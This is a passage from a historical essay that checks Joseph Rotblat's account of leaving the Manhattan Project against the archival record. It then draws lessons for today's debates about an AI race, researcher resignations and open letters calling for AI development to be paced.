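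De Silva still didn't trust Rotblat and insisted that he tell nobody why he was leaving. According to The New York Review of Books, security officials threatened to arrest him if he did. Chadwick suggested the cover story that Rotblat was worried about his wife, which Rotblat told Sherwin was "partly true". His colleagues gave him a farewell party, but he could not tell them why he was leaving. The cover story has confused the history ever since, because he really was worried about his wife, and this was very likely one of the personal elements he left out of the essay.

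### The lost box

Rotblat wrote that before leaving Los Alamos he packed all his research notes, letters and other records in a box his assistant had made. He stayed a few days with the Chadwicks in Washington, and Chadwick helped him put the box on the train to New York. When Rotblat arrived in New York a few hours later, the box was gone, and he never got it back. According to the museum's profile, de Silva was suspected of taking it to keep the papers out of Soviet hands.

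This is the only part of the essay that historians can check against physical evidence, and the evidence counts against it. Rotblat's papers went to the Churchill Archives Centre in Cambridge after his death. Martin Underwood, a physicist who has written several pieces on Rotblat, found many personal papers from Los Alamos among them. In *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013), he judged the archive inconsistent with parts of Rotblat's account. For example, the University of Cambridge's catalogue entry *United States of America* lists an unsigned memorandum from Oppenheimer, dated 5 May 1944, appointing Rotblat to the laboratory's coordinating council, which is the sort of paper that should have been in the box.

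Rotblat may well have lost a box on that train, but he cannot have lost everything from Los Alamos for good, as the essay implies he did. The discrepancy could be innocent. He may have carried some papers separately, someone may have returned the box later, or he may have collected copies over the years, since the same file contains photocopies and material from the 1990s. No claim about his motive depends on the box, but the story shows how wrong one of his vivid, confident memories could be.

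### "The only scientist to leave"

The best-known claim about Rotblat, that he was the only scientist to leave the project, comes in several versions, some much easier to defend than others. The GBH summary calls him "the only scientist ever to quit" the project, which is false. The physicist Edward Condon, Oppenheimer's first deputy at Los Alamos, resigned in 1943 after about six weeks, largely because he could not stand Groves's security rules. *Retrospective*, Holdren's obituary of Rotblat in *Science*, more carefully calls him the only scientist who left "on moral grounds" once it was clear that Germany would fail to get a bomb. Cathcart counted him as "one of only two scientists" to quit Los Alamos in this way, but did not name the other.

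Even Holdren's version is hard to prove. Security officers made Rotblat give a false reason for leaving, and few people outside his circle knew the true one until 1985. Anyone else who left quietly on principle would probably have been recorded as leaving for family reasons or a transfer. The most the evidence supports is that Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left for the reason he did.

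Other physicists also objected to the bomb on moral grounds, and some refused to work on it at all. *Shadow of the Bomb*, Marnham's review of Brown's biography, names Max Born and Lise Meitner, who had explained fission with Frisch in 1939. Franco Rasetti, who had worked with Enrico Fermi in Rome, turned down an invitation to join the British and Canadian team in Montreal. Ludwik Wertenstein had told Rotblat in 1939 that he would never do such work. They arguably took a stricter position than Rotblat, who thought building a bomb was justified as long as Germany might build one. But they never had to leave colleagues during the war with a security file open on them, as he did.

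Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944, while German armies were attacking in the Ardennes and more than four months before Germany surrendered. Some retellings wrongly have him leaving after Germany's defeat, and Wellerstein's post began from that version too. He left because there was no German bomb, even though Germany was still fighting. Leaving in May 1945 would have been an easier decision, since by then nobody could believe that the bomb was needed against Hitler.

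### Why the others stayed

Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined out of fear of Germany, and in the essay he asked why they didn't leave as well. He could not discuss it with them once he had announced that he was going, so he relied on earlier conversations and on much later ones. The most common reason he heard was scientific curiosity. People wanted to know whether the calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed with him that the work should stop but feared for their careers. He thought these groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were "not bothered by moral scruples" and happy to let others decide.

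Rotblat later gave further reasons why the scientists kept working. In 1998 he told the National Security Archive that news of Japanese cruelty to prisoners had changed many people's minds about using the bomb. In *The Early Days of Pugwash*, published in Physics Today, he said they continued largely out of inertia, because they had gone so far that they wanted to see the work finished. Richard Feynman, who was at Los Alamos in his twenties, explained his own behaviour in a similar way. According to Byers, he told the BBC rather ruefully, shortly before his death, that in the rush he forgot to think about why he had joined.

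The harshest item on the list, that most scientists had no scruples, also has the least evidence. Rotblat was judging hundreds of people, most of whom he had never asked. He also left out an important reason for staying, that many of them didn't know in December 1944 what he knew. Chadwick passed intelligence to him privately, while Groves was trying to keep the news about Germany from spreading. A physicist who still feared a German bomb that winter had the same reason to stay that Rotblat had until the autumn. The fairer comparison is with people who stayed after 8 May 1945, when everyone knew that Germany was beaten, and his question does apply to them.

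Some scientists who stayed on the project objected. In June 1945, a committee under James Franck at the project's Chicago laboratory, where the main problems had been solved and people had more time to think, sent the government a report opposing a surprise atomic attack on Japan. The government went ahead with the attack, but it had at least received the objection. Rotblat had agreed to keep quiet about his reasons for leaving, so his departure put no pressure on anyone.

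Leaving was also easier for him in some ways, because he reported to Chadwick rather than to Oppenheimer and had a university post waiting in Liverpool. When Sherwin asked what had set him apart from the others, Rotblat said, without claiming a better conscience, that people in any large group react to the same events in different ways, and "there's bound to be somebody who is at one end of the spectrum."

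## From Pugwash to the AI debate, 1945–2026

Rotblat's departure did not delay the bomb. Los Alamos tested one in July 1945, and the United States dropped two on Japan in August. His example also could not persuade others to leave, because he gave no full public account of his departure until the 1985 essay.

He also stayed in nuclear physics for several years. He restarted the Liverpool cyclotron and, according to Finney, was in full charge of the laboratory's research from 1948 to 1950. Wellerstein, citing Brown, reports that Rotblat also taught nuclear physics to people who he knew would go on to Britain's atomic programme. This is hard to reconcile with a clean break in 1944. According to Brown, Rotblat decided to campaign against nuclear weapons and to become a medical physicist after Hiroshima. In 1950 he moved to St Bartholomew's Hospital in London, where he studied the effects of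 radiation on living tissue.

An American hydrogen bomb test in March 1954 made Rotblat a public figure. The test covered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive dust, though the boat was outside the exclusion zone. A Japanese scientist told Rotblat what the dust contained, and he worked out that most of the bomb's energy came from fission, which meant it produced far more radioactive fallout than the public had heard. He released his findings despite official opposition. In 1955 he signed the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, a warning about nuclear war by the philosopher Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein. The manifesto led to the first of the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, held in a Nova Scotia village in 1957, where scientists from East and West could discuss arms control without being quoted by name. Rotblat ran Pugwash as secretary-general until 1973 and was later its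 president. *The Manhattan Project Scientist Who Quit* (Milne and Hinde, 2005) credits Pugwash with keeping lines of communication open and helping to prepare important arms-control treaties. Rotblat and Pugwash shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize.

In his Nobel lecture, Rotblat said that whistleblowing should become part of a scientist's ethos, even though whistleblowers might suffer severely for it. His example was Mordechai Vanunu, then in prison for revealing Israel's nuclear weapons programme. He also wanted a voluntary oath for scientists, like the one doctors take. In *Science and Humanity in the 21st Century* (1999), he proposed that committees of eminent scientists review research for long-term dangers, and said that preventing those dangers should come first, even if it meant temporarily restraining some research.

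The oath he promoted came from Pugwash's student group in the United States. Scientists who take it promise not to use their education "for any purpose intended to harm human beings or the environment." The biologist Lewis Wolpert objected that this would rule out all defence work. He asked whether anyone would have praised Western scientists for their principles if they had refused to build the bomb and Germany had then built one and won the war. Rotblat had faced that choice in 1939 and decided to build the bomb. Since he intended it to prevent harm, he could arguably have taken the oath first, so the oath would not settle the hardest cases.

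Rotblat ended the 1985 essay by admitting that he was not an absolute pacifist. If a similar situation arose, he wrote, "I cannot guarantee that I would not behave in the same way."

### Rotblat in arguments about AI

At the Nobel ceremonies of December 2024, AI researchers received science prizes and a group of Japanese atomic bomb survivors received the Peace Prize. The mathematician Y Cooper took this as a warning in the Scientific American article *This Year’s Nobel Prizes Are a Warning about AI*. Cooper presents Rotblat as a model for AI researchers and quotes him on how scientists forget why they are building something: "you just go on for the sake of producing a gadget". Cooper thinks this accurately describes AI research today.

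Cooper's history is less accurate. The essay dates the end of the German bomb effort to 1944, when the Allies learned it had ended, rather than 1942, and wrongly implies that Rotblat left after the Nazi threat was over. Cooper's dates suggest that the Allies were in a real race for most of the Manhattan Project, but they spent more than two years racing against a German effort that had already ended.

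Cooper compares Rotblat with Ed Newton-Rex, who resigned from Stability AI because it trained its models on copyrighted work without paying, and with Suchir Balaji, who left OpenAI over similar concerns. Newton-Rex and Balaji left on principle, but they objected to how their employers did the work, while Rotblat thought the work itself no longer had a purpose.

Common Dreams' *No, We Don’t Need a New Manhattan Project for AI* cites Rotblat to oppose the US Department of Energy's call for a "new Manhattan Project" to win the AI race. It quotes his complaint that scientists created the nuclear age in secrecy, against the basic principles of science. It also calls him the sole scientist to resign on ethical grounds, though this can't be proved.

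Other writers tell the story of the race against Germany without mentioning Rotblat. Posner (2026), in *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?*, opens with the letter that Einstein and Leo Szilard sent to President Roosevelt in 1939, and says the bomb was built to win the war and save lives. Once Germany was out of the race, the bomb could still help the Allies win the war against Japan, but it was no longer useful as the deterrent Rotblat had in mind. AI researchers who learn the history from Posner's version will not see why anyone would have left the Manhattan Project in 1944.

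Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, asks why people keep building AI that they think could destroy civilization. He looks for answers in the reasons that Szilard, Oppenheimer, Bohr and others had for continuing to work on the bomb. One reason he finds is that the enemy would build it if they did not, but he does not include Rotblat, who stopped when he learned that this was false.

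Fortune (2024) presents Pugwash as a model for limiting the dangers of AI and credits it with laying the foundations of the non-proliferation treaties, a bigger claim than Milne and Hinde make. In July 2026, Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders issued something close to a new Russell–Einstein Manifesto from the Vatican. Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin (2026) reported in *AI for peace* that the group warned that the combination of AI and nuclear weapons was eroding human control over decisions about survival, and urged world leaders to halt both arms races. Gibbons (2026), however, argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

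### Checking that there is a rival

The German case is a good argument for checking whether a rival exists before racing it, and for continuing to check. By 1942 British intelligence had much less reason to fear a German bomb than in 1940, but hardly any of what it knew reached the scientists working on the Allied bomb.

The United States repeated the mistake in the late 1950s. Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on nuclear war plans at the RAND Corporation, recalled in *The Doomsday Machine* official predictions that the Soviet Union would have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961. A new intelligence estimate in 1961 put the number at four, while the United States had about forty.

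AI developers clearly have rivals, whereas Germany in 1944 did not even have a working reactor. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best model anyone can download, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The true gap may be wider, because the leading laboratories have stronger models that they haven't released.

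Common Dreams says that nobody today can "invoke the specter of an existential adversary". Since China is clearly able to compete, this can only be a claim about what China wants. It might be right. A company can release an excellent model without trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and without planning to use it against anyone. But aims are harder to observe than capabilities. Intelligence services can count chips and data centres, and can notice when leading researchers stop publishing, much as Peierls looked for missing German physicists. They could not be certain from this evidence what a government intends to do with its computers.

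People are also good at explaining away evidence that a rival is not racing, as Groves's staff did with the openly published German papers. Anyone who promises to stop if there turns out to be no race should therefore decide beforehand what evidence would convince them.

Racing to build superintelligence may not help, even against a real rival. The Allies could have stored the bomb Rotblat wanted as a deterrent, and it would have done nothing by itself. But many people who fear superintelligence think its makers could lose control of it, in which case building it first would protect nobody.

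People who favour racing have a good answer. If someone is going to build the technology anyway, it is better that a careful developer gets there first, because only a developer in the lead can slow down to deal with dangers. I think this is the right argument to have, but its strength depends on the size of the lead and on the leader's willingness to give it up by slowing down.

 

A three-month lead leaves little time to solve a hard safety problem. Racing may not lengthen it either, because rivals learn from the leader. Klaus Fuchs, a member of the British Mission, passed bomb secrets to the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb in 1949.

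### Leaving or staying

Rotblat worked on the bomb for a reason that could turn out to be false, and he left when it did. Some of his admirers suggest setting such conditions deliberately. Before joining a risky project, people would write down why they are joining, what would make them leave at once and what would make them seriously consider leaving, then share the list with someone they trust. This way, they make the judgement before they have colleagues to disappoint or an exciting problem to finish. The obvious weakness is that the list may not include what goes wrong.

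Jacob Coxon, who trained new models at Anthropic, quit in September 2026. Philbrick (2026) reported that Coxon had moved there from OpenAI earlier that year because Anthropic had a reputation for caring more about safety, but had concluded that neither company was acting responsibly. His quoted remarks do not mention Rotblat, but he too had stopped believing in his reason for being there. Unlike Rotblat, he could explain himself in public straight away. *Anthropic Was Meant to Be the More Responsible AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) also covered his warning the next day.

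The usual argument against resigning is that somebody else will do the work. Rotblat's case supports it, since his leaving did not delay the bomb. Chadwick seems to have reasoned the same way. In a 1969 interview that Tallarita quotes, he said he had realized in the spring of 1941 that a bomb was inevitable, because some country would build one. He said he started taking sleeping pills then and had taken them every night since, but he still went on to head the British Mission.

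But people are responsible for what they do as well as for the difference it makes. A getaway driver is still guilty even if the gang could have hired someone else. People are also harder to replace when they have rare skills, and much harder when many leave together. In 1995 Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, called on scientists everywhere to stop developing weapons of mass destruction. Rotblat read the statement in his Nobel lecture and added that if all scientists heeded it, the arms race would be over. This is true, but a scientist deciding whether to resign can't make that decision for the others.

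Someone who leaves also gives up influence. Rotblat lost his seat on the laboratory's coordinating council and had no part in the 1945 arguments about using the bomb. He may not have been able to do much had he stayed. The Franck report did not stop the attack on Japan, and Szilard's petition, signed by about 70 scientists that July, never reached President Truman.

Rotblat won his audience through his work on fallout and his years of organizing. His departure cannot explain it, because the public did not know why he had left until three decades after the Russell–Einstein Manifesto. Bethe stayed until the bomb was finished and still became a prominent critic of nuclear weapons. The better argument for leaving is that Rotblat no longer wanted to help build a weapon he thought had no purpose, and this holds whether or not leaving gained him influence.

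Rotblat's silence was the most damaging part of the bargain. Ellsberg believed that officials imposed it to keep him from inspiring others to leave. AI researchers, by contrast, have been able to protest together and in public. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signers kept their jobs and access to information, and a company would find it far harder to replace hundreds of people than one. But signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, and the signers may still be doing the work they are worried about.

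Protest by insiders has sometimes worked. In 2018 Google employees, including Meredith Whittaker, objected to Project Maven, a Defense Department contract to develop AI for military drones. According to Scientific American, their pressure made Google drop it. Szilard's petitioners had a much weaker position, because secrecy kept them from appealing to the public and the bombs were nearly ready. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) concludes that scientists have considerable influence, whereas Posner writes that those on the Manhattan Project felt powerless. Both can be accurate, since the physicists had great influence in 1939, when governments needed them to explain what a bomb was, but very little by the summer of 1945.

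### Projects that outlive their reasons

Work at Los Alamos continued after Germany surrendered, and Cooper and others take this as a warning that a project can continue after the reason for it is gone. Defenders of the project can reply that it still had a good reason, which was to end the war with Japan, and that its leaders had never seen the bomb only as a deterrent against Germany. On this view, Rotblat and many of his colleagues had wrongly assumed that the project existed for the same reason they had joined it.

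That reply may excuse Groves, but it makes the warning more useful to employees. A researcher might join an AI company to keep a careful developer ahead of China. But the company also has investors, customers and domestic competitors. If the researcher learned that China had given up, the company would still have most of its reasons to continue.

Governments do sometimes stop developing a weapon. In 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. This did not end the race, because Soviet leaders assumed that the Americans were cheating and went on to build the largest biological weapons programme in history.

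Rotblat did not expect individual conscience to be enough. "Our concepts of morality seem to get thrown overboard once military action starts," he wrote in 1985, and he concluded that the priority was to keep such a situation from developing. By that reasoning, an international effort to pace AI, like the one the July letter asked for, would do more good than any number of resignations after a race has begun.
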